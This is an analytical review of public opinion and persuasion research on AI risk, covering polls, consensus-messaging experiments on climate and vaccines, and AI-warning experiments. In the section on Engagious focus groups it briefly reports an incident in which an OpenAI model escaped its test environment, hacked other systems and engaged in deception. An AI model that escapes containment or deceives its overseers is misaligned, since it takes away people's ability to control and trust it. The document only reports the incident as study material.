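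People are more likely to expect AI to change society than to change their own lives. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 61% of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of those with jobs expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. Many of these people must be imagining a smaller change than agriculture or industry brought, since those changed almost everyone's life.

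### Liberals and conservatives

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Zaller's theory explains the 2023 figures well. Neither party had taken a clear position on superintelligence, so their supporters had no cues that would lead them to differ. The theory explains the later figures only in part. If leaders had split between endorsing the warnings and dismissing them, conservatives should have become less worried, but they hardly changed. It seems more likely that liberals accepted a message that conservatives either didn't hear or ignored.

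There is some direct evidence that liberals and conservatives respond differently to the same message. Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Conservatives may have been rejecting the messengers more than the claim, since all three are businessmen rather than independent scientists.

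Other polls suggest that the partisan split is recent or fairly specific to catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they expected AI to affect the country badly, a smaller gap than in the spring. Majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, however, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

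Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. YouGov also asked whether people were concerned that an unspecified technology would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. Liberals could have become more worried about technology in general, or about the future under a Republican president.

The pattern can reverse when people have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. Rethink Priorities found that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were more likely than other British voters to mention AI. Both surveys allowed only three answers, and voters on the left often used one on climate change. In the American survey, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so these results don't show that the right was more worried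 about AI.

A better test of Zaller's theory would be whether the split is widest among people who follow the news closely. If liberals are reacting to something else, such as worries about their own jobs, there is no particular reason to expect this pattern.

### Ranking it as a priority and acting on it

In Jain's poll of American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI.

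Among the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, about 7% (2 in 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% (4 in 73) of the other 73%. Rounding makes both numbers uncertain, but people who say AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading political issue.

This may mean that they don't really believe it. Their priorities may also be reasonable, because the poll question set no date. A voter who thinks AI will destroy humanity in 200 years can sensibly worry about rent first, and so can one who sees nothing the government could do about it. Ruth the pharmacist, who put prices and hospitals first, is a typical voter in this respect.

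People are much more likely to support strict measures when a pollster proposes them. In 2023, 63% of Americans told the Sentience Institute they supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In Bryson Gillette's survey two years later, only 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but respondents could instead say that developers should first confirm it was safe and controllable. In total, 64% chose one of these two answers. Many of the people who backed a ban in 2023 may therefore have wanted a conditional ban rather than a permanent one.

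Bryson Gillette also asked whom people would trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted, but a fifth of respondents trusted nobody. People get most of their information about AI from social media and the traditional news media, so even a trusted expert's warning usually reaches them secondhand.

The clearest sign of people acting on their views is opposition to data centres. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Over the same four months, their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. People may oppose a data centre nearby because of electricity bills or pollution, whatever they think of superintelligence, so local opposition doesn't by itself show that belief in superintelligence has spread.

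## Experiments on expert consensus in climate, vaccines and food

Researchers can test whether expert opinion changes the public's mind by telling a random group of people what experts think and telling the rest nothing. They have done this most often with climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccines, on which scientists agree far more than the public does. A single message usually changes people's idea of what experts think by a lot, their own beliefs by a little, and their support for action hardly at all. In one Czech experiment, however, a message about doctors' opinions raised vaccination by about four percentage points.

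### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed the gateway belief model to explain how a consensus message works. Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist, thinks that about two-thirds of climate scientists blame people for climate change. The model predicts four changes:

1. She reads that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and raises her estimate.
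2. She becomes surer that the climate is changing and that people are the cause.
3. She worries about it more.
4. She becomes more supportive of action against it.

Ruth's estimate of scientific agreement is the "gateway" because the message affects everything else through it. According to Rode (2021), most people don't examine the complicated evidence themselves, so they treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong that evidence is. The message doesn't mention danger or policy, so its effect should shrink from one step to the next.

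*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered questions about climate change before and after seeing either a version of the 97% message or unrelated material. The message raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points out of 100. Each one-point rise in perceived agreement went with an estimated rise of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points in belief that people cause it.

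The effect shrinks quickly between the message and support for action. Multiplying these estimates along every route shows that the 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement adds about 1.5 points to belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 points to belief that people cause it, 1.3 points to worry and only 0.5 points to support for action.

### Larger experiments

Later experiments were bigger and measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by a measure of how much individuals vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person who saw the message scored higher than 69% of those who didn't, while a d of 0.1 means higher than only 54%.

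Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran it with 10,527 people across six continents.

| Outcome | US, 2019 (as published) | US, 2019 (rescaled) | 27 countries, 2024 |
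|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scientists thought to agree | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The published American figures are about twice as large as the international ones, mostly because the two teams used different calculations. Van der Linden's team divided by the variation in how much people changed their answers, while Većkalov's team compared the answers people gave after the message. The rescaled column shows the American results divided by how much people's answers varied, which makes the comparison fairer. With this rescaling, the two experiments agree closely after the first step.

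The first step was smaller in the 27-country test partly because participants had less to learn. Before seeing the message, they guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 67% in the American experiment. They were also unusually well educated, with 68% holding a degree. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action.

They also tested a stronger message, which added that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis. It didn't increase worry or support any more than the simple one. Participants had already guessed 84%, so the message added little to what they believed. Većkalov's team also suspects that 88% may be too low, because even a little dissent among experts can make a message less convincing.

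*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. The effects were similar for climate change and GM food, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

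Some people may not know what a scientific consensus is. In another experiment, van Stekelenburg's team explained the term to participants before telling them what most scientists thought. According to Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change*, this helped correct false beliefs about GM food safety but worked less well for climate change. People may have firmer opinions about the climate, or may have heard the message too often. The second explanation fits the 27-country test, in which the message had the largest effect on people least familiar with it.

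### The dispute over the 2015 experiment

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the 2015 data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He found that the 2015 paper's before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support combined people who had seen the message with people who hadn't. When he separated them, support for action had risen by 2.1 points more in the message group, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in belief that climate change is happening could also easily be chance. Worry and belief in human causes did rise significantly more in the message group, but the message explained less than 1% of the variation in either. Afterwards, 27% of the message group gave the highest possible answer on support for action, compared with 29% of the control group, who had read about things like a *Star Wars* cartoon.

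Kahan also criticised the mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether the message changed people's beliefs by changing their estimates of scientific agreement. The researchers had assigned the message at random but couldn't do the same with the estimates, so in his view the link between those estimates and people's own beliefs was only a correlation. For instance, someone in an agreeable mood might give higher answers to every question the second time, even if none of her answers influenced the others.

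In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that a message can work through a chain of steps even when its total effect on the last step is too small to detect. Only 115 of the 1,104 participants were in the control group, which made the comparison imprecise. The researchers had also looked for signs that the message affected later steps by any route other than perceived agreement, and found none.

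They are right about precision, but this also weakens their original claim. Kahan's figures imply that the experiment could have distinguished only a difference in support of at least about 2.6 points from chance, while the model's estimates predict a difference of half a point. So the experiment could neither confirm nor refute the last step, although the 2015 paper called its findings the "strongest evidence to date" that public understanding of the consensus matters.

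The 2019 experiment had equal groups and found a significant effect at every step, so the message evidently influences people, at least in the United States. It also shows why a control group is essential. Worry rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the message, but also by 0.18 among those who didn't, so the message accounts for only about 0.10 points of the increase.

Kahan's objection about correlation still applies. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they couldn't fully establish that changes in belief and worry cause the change in support. Establishing this would require separate experiments that alter belief or worry directly. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found significant effects all the way to support for action. Pooling the studies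 makes the estimates more precise, but doesn't show that the correlations within each study are causal.

Van der Linden's team argues that small effects matter when a message reaches a whole country. They estimate that an effect size (d) of 0.15 is roughly equivalent to raising support from 50% to 54%, and the Brexit referendum was closer than that. But the effect they measured on support was 0.09, and it was 0.02 in the 27-country test.

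### Identity and years of campaigning

Kahan argues more broadly that opinions on climate change have become signs of which political group a person belongs to. A conservative who accepts the scientists' conclusion may lose standing among his friends, while his opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. He therefore has good reason to explain away whatever he hears about a consensus. In its strong form, this theory predicts that telling people about the consensus will drive liberals and conservatives further apart.

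Telling people about the scientific consensus has rarely backfired among conservatives. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, perhaps because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76%. In the 27-country test, people on the right also changed their estimates slightly more. One American experiment found that the message backfired among strong supporters of free markets, but some of the same researchers failed to reproduce the result in a larger sample.

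A consensus message can still provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing an opinion, without backfiring overall. Rode (2022) discusses a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues in which reactance to a consensus message reduced support for climate policy. The study didn't establish the message's total effect, which could have been positive if it persuaded more people than it annoyed.

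A weaker form of Kahan's theory fits the results better: people can accept that scientists agree without feeling obliged to agree with them. Conservatives in the 2019 experiment learned more than liberals about what scientists think, but there was no reliable sign that their own beliefs, worry or support changed more.

Kahan also notes that campaigners had publicised the climate consensus for more than a decade without much visible result. Van der Linden's team answers that opponents were spreading doubt over the same years. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised making the lack of scientific certainty a central issue, because the public would change its views if it thought the science was settled. The team adds that Americans' awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change have both risen since 2010. These increases don't prove that publicising the consensus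 worked, since hotter summers or a change of president could also have influenced opinion. Both sides accept that an experiment may overstate a message's effect outside the laboratory, where Kahan expects it to compete with other messages and with people's loyalty to their own group.

### Czech doctors and COVID-19 vaccines

Participants in an experiment may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. To prevent this, van der Linden's team hid the climate questions among others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They told participants that a computer had picked the 97% statement at random from a large database, and asked about a *Star Wars* film before repeating the climate questions. Even so, asking people to estimate the percentage after they have read "97%" partly tests their memory. In the 2015 experiment, nearly a third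 of those who saw the message answered exactly 97.

Observing what people do months later is a much better test. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues did this in the Czech Republic for *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022). In February 2021 they surveyed 9,650 doctors, of whom 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. About 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, so the survey seems to have been accurate.

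Nearly nine in ten of the 2,101 adults surveyed underestimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines. The average guess across the sample was 61%, and the most common was 50%. Most people thought doctors were about evenly divided, and few thought that almost all were opposed. Bartoš's team suspects that journalists contributed to this misperception by giving supporters and sceptics equal time.

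In March 2021 the researchers showed half of these people, chosen at random, three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' trust were 5 points higher than the control group's. This increase closed less than a fifth of the gap between the public's average guess and the truth. The difference in vaccination appeared gradually as more people became eligible. By July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were 4 to 5 points more likely to have had one, and this difference remained until the study ended in November.

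Averaged over those months, the effect was 3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for. Even at the lower figure, the charts persuaded about one in eight of those who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. But the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.5 points.

A demand effect is an unlikely explanation, because few people would keep up a lie for eight months to please a survey company. When a different company asked the same people about vaccination, only two of those who had reported being vaccinated said they weren't. People who had seen the charts were also as willing and able as others to give details from their official vaccination certificates.

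The lasting result contrasts with a climate experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), which Kahan cites. Their participants became more convinced that people cause climate change, but six months later their beliefs no longer differed significantly from what they were before the message. The difference may arise partly because someone persuaded for just a few weeks in the summer of 2021 still counted as vaccinated in November, even if the belief had faded. But people who had seen the charts were also about 4 points more likely to want a booster that autumn, so their attitude seems to have lasted too, unless having one dose made them want another.

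This large change in behaviour went with only a 5-point change in perceived agreement, while a 16-point change in the 2019 climate experiment barely affected support for action. Doctors' willingness to take a vaccine is direct evidence about whether a patient should take it, but climate scientists' agreement about the cause of warming is much weaker evidence about whether a carbon tax is worth paying. Czech adults also had to decide within months, and the charts seem to have worked mainly on those who hadn't planned to get vaccinated.

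### Whether AI meets the conditions

A consensus message needs a measurable consensus, a public that underestimates it and a source that people trust. The Czech experiment met all three conditions. Every Czech doctor must belong to the same medical chamber, so the researchers knew whom to survey, and the doctors' answers were nearly unanimous.

AI has no such register of experts, and most researchers invited to surveys don't reply. Whether a consensus exists depends on the claim. In Field's survey, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but even that is below the 88% that added nothing in the climate test. Researchers have no consensus on the date of AGI or the probability of extinction. Campaigners can therefore truthfully announce broad agreement only on fairly vague claims, which give people less information about what to expect.

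It is also unclear whether the public underestimates how many experts expect transformative AI. Anyone who thinks the heads of AI companies speak for the whole field would overestimate how many experts agree that AGI is near, and an accurate message about expert opinion would make them less convinced that it is.

Trust is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting, since Americans name university researchers among the people they would most trust for guidance on AI safety. The climate experiments leave some doubt about how much trust matters. In the 27-country test, people with little trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. But people can believe a report of what scientists think without trusting the scientists. Trust should matter more when people decide whether to adopt the scientists'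 view, but that test didn't examine whether it does.

Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which a consensus message persuaded fewer people when someone contested it. Climate campaigners' organised opponents were mostly outside the field, but well-known AI researchers would contradict anyone who announced a consensus on superintelligence. Even a successful message would probably have an effect closer to that of the climate experiments than to that of the Czech one, because people who come to believe in transformative AI have no specific step to take, such as booking a vaccination.

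## Experiments on AI warnings and forecasts

Experiments on AI messages are fewer and mostly less thorough than those on climate change and vaccines. In most of them, a single message raises concern about whatever it describes. There is much weaker evidence that a message changes what people want the government to do or when they expect AI to take over their work. In the largest experiment to vary both the content of a message and who delivered it, the content mattered far more.

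### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI and work. Three randomly assigned groups first read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The only difference between these groups was the forecast date for the arrival of "transformative AI", which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

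Earlier forecast dates generally didn't make people more worried or more supportive of any policy, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang found more concern about technological unemployment in the three forecast groups combined than in the control group, but no more support for the policies. People's estimates of when they would lose their jobs also hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

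Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than 2026. But according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the worry was about losing a job within the next decade. A forecast for 2060 gives no reason to worry about that. Reading about the subject may have made people uneasy whatever the date, and the difference in which group's increase was statistically significant may have been due to chance.

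With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect differences between groups as small as about 0.16 standard deviations. The climate experiments found effects on support for action of less than 0.1 standard deviations, so Menon and Zhang could easily have missed an effect that small. Their result does rule out a large response to the news that experts expect AI to replace workers within two years. It can't show whether attributing the forecast to experts made a difference, because no group read the same forecast without that attribution.

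The researchers called the public's expectations about automation "remarkably stable". The expectations stayed stable when people read one short text, but Pew's polls on jobs show that they changed over the next two years.

Employers seem to respond more to information about their own trade. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave some tax firms information about how far machines could automate particular tax jobs. Firms that learned about tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks, whom the information didn't cover, so they weren't just repeating a number they had read. They also knew the work they were judging, whereas most of Menon and Zhang's participants had no way to check a forecast about transformative AI.

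### Extinction headlines and other stories

Some critics think extinction warnings distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in tone.

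The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a higher rating may mean only that they now thought it possible. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance given how many hypotheses the researchers were testing.

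The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So extinction warnings don't seem to make individual readers care less about other problems, though they could still take newspaper space from other stories.

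Stories about one person raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Concern rose after both, but significantly more after the stories about one victim, which readers found more vivid. The most compelling story was about someone killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only invented one, so a warning about the future can apparently be as compelling as real news if it describes a specific victim.

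Messages about existential risk did worst in a test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The test aimed to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were shown 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs did best, followed by children. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

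This method ranks the messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them works. Even if all 18 would persuade a reader to sign a petition, one would still rank last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower the whole theme's score, as happened with mental health.

Trippenbach and his colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do so. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But they were arguing for a campaign about jobs and children, and the result supports that campaign.

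Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. One proposed explanation is that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death, but then the weapons messages should have done just as badly. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a superintelligence.

### Scientists, journalists and company heads

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) independently varied a message's content and source. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, or to read nothing. Half the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the table gives each message's effect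 relative to that group.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the messenger made a difference of at most two points. Among the many other outcomes, it detectably affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges.

The experiment shows that people respond to scientists about as much second-hand as first-hand, which matters for someone like Ruth, the pharmacist, who hears about AI research from television. It isn't good evidence against expert endorsement, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings and both versions therefore had scientific backing. Testing whether that backing itself makes a difference would require a third version of the message with no scientists in it.

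The effects were much larger than in the climate experiments, possibly because few people had a settled view of AI's energy use. Reading any of the messages made people rate themselves as less well informed about the subject. Although the negative message was only about energy, it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive message had no significant effect on those expectations. The negative message raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points, so here too policy views changed less than beliefs.

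*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that compared a broader range of sources, but so far only the raw data are available. In the experiment, 635 Chinese adults read a mock social-media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. With about 106 people per source, the data could reveal only fairly large differences.

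Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers a second round of focus groups, held in August. In the July round, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei had failed to persuade conservatives. The company replaced them with the story of a recent incident where an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

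If a real incident persuades people whom famous names don't, that supports the view that the public reacts more to what AI does than to what experts say about it. But the comparison is loose, because different people took part each time and Engagious changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. The participants also hadn't seen the incident themselves, but believed an account of it from a source they apparently had no reason to distrust.

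Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants evidently doubted the benefits of transformative AI as well as its dangers, since they didn't believe many of the script's claims about dramatic improvements in health, food production and the economy.

### Arguments about the risk

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports an informal poll on which arguments persuade the public, conducted by AI Impacts, which also runs the surveys of AI researchers. In the main round, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven texts, and then gave a second estimate. Ten texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

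After reading, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. Excluding the control text, estimates rose by about 1.3 points on average. Participants rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, even though it contained no argument for the danger. How compelling people find a text is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, which is a problem for message tests like Trippenbach's that rely on such judgements.

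The text about expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. It said that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while participants across the polls had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One reader of the results suggested that the example had pulled people's answers down towards 5%. If so, the text may have persuaded people to lower their estimates, which is reasonable for someone who trusts experts and learns that their number is lower than hers. Only about 45 people read each text, though, so this one could also have come last by chance.

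Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them, though outside an experiment the public usually hears both sides.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study by Wilson, who campaigns for AI safety. Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned. One text described expert opinion, including the finding that most surveyed researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. It came second, behind a story about people gradually losing control of AI, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

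The two studies probably disagree because they asked different questions. Wilson asked people whether they had become more concerned, which encourages a yes, while AI Impacts asked for a number twice and calculated the change. A fifth of Wilson's sample were also friends and family. Wilson's text mentioned an open letter and several famous names as well as the survey figure, so the figure's effect can't be separated from theirs.

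Other studies asked people for a rating before and after they saw a message, but had no control group. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* used this design with online questionnaires. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale after people saw an item from *The Economist*. Part of such a rise may come from answering the same question twice, since in the 2019 climate experiment worry rose even among people who hadn't seen the message.

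### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence could cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections and questions with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys they could match.

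The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. They chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so moving up one range in the middle of the scale counted as a 20-point change.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
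| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

The self-described experts could have raised their estimates, because people's estimates before the talk didn't depend on how familiar they were with the subject. They had probably heard the arguments already. AI experts who read short passages for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* didn't detectably change their views either. The two Harvard experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend.

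Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were impressed by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little before it, while people who found it unconvincing might have remembered being well informed. This could explain part of the pattern in the table.

The study had no control group, such as people who wanted to attend but whom a lottery sent to a lecture on something else. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, since the news is unlikely to have changed much in an hour. But the researchers can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice, or from pressure to agree with a speaker in the room, which may be greatest for newcomers. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than the others, the true average change was smaller than the surveys showed.

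The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls. The Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their figure. Even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so their reaction is a poor guide to how Ruth would respond if she saw the same talk on television.

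Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated the event. The two also chose the questions and interpreted the answers. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they list most of these limitations themselves. The safest conclusion is that an hour of argument can make some interested newcomers more worried, at least while they are still at the event.

### The missing experiment on expert agreement

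No published experiment seems to have told a random group of people what share of AI researchers expect or fear transformative AI, and compared them with a group that wasn't told. The closest is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which applied the gateway belief model to AI's benefits. In two experiments, consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research. Kahan's objection to the climate studies may apply too, because the abstract reports only this indirect effect. The messages also weren't about how powerful AI will become, or when.

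To fill the gap, researchers would first have to ask people how many AI researchers they think hold the view. Telling people the actual number should make those who guessed too high less worried and those who guessed too low more worried, so averaging everyone's answers could hide both effects.

They would then assign people at random to read one of four texts:

- something unrelated to AI
- a claim about AI, with no source
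- the same claim, with the share of AI researchers who accept it
- the same claim, with the names of company heads who accept it

Comparing the third group with the second would isolate the effect of expert agreement, which none of the studies so far has done. Each claim would need its own version of the experiment, because testing a message about extinction can't show how people respond to expert views on when AGI will arrive.

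Even a true message would need careful wording. Where the median estimate of extinction risk in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was exactly 5%, campaigners could truthfully say that at least half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and their opponents could say that at least half gave 5% or less. Experimenters should test both wordings and tell participants that most of the researchers invited to the survey didn't reply.

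Several months later, a different survey company could ask the same people to name the country's most important problems before mentioning AI. This would show whether the message had made AI more salient to them or had only changed their answers just after they read it. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, similar to the climate message's effect on belief that people cause climate change, would require about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in total. Detecting an effect half that size would require a total of about 25,000.

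## What happened to opinion after prominent AI experts spoke out

Experiments measure what people think minutes after they read a warning, but real warnings reach people through the news over days or weeks, alongside other news. AI researchers and company heads have issued several warnings that made headlines around the world, most notably in May 2023 and September 2026. In polls taken soon after each of those two, most Americans said they took the danger seriously, but where a pollster had asked the same question beforehand, the answers had barely changed.

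### How to measure a warning's effect

To tell whether a warning changed opinion, an analyst needs polls from before and after it that asked the same kind of sample the same question in the same words. The analyst also has to check what else happened between the polls.

Suppose 40% of people say they are worried about AI on 1 September, a famous scientist issues a warning on the 8th, and 50% are worried on the 15th. The warning may have caused all, some or none of the rise. If worry about nuclear war rose by eight points in the same fortnight, people were probably becoming more worried in general, and the warning may account for only two points. If worry about AI had been climbing by five points a week since July, the warning may account for none. A pollster can check for both by asking about other dangers and by polling often enough to see when the rise began.

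Small changes between polls may also be due to chance. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about three.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Thirteen days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the world must take such warnings seriously.

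Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Asking whether people supported or opposed it gave similar results (58% and 22%). But nobody had polled the public on the statement before the signatories published it, so the poll can't show that they persuaded anyone, and many of the 59% might have agreed a year earlier.

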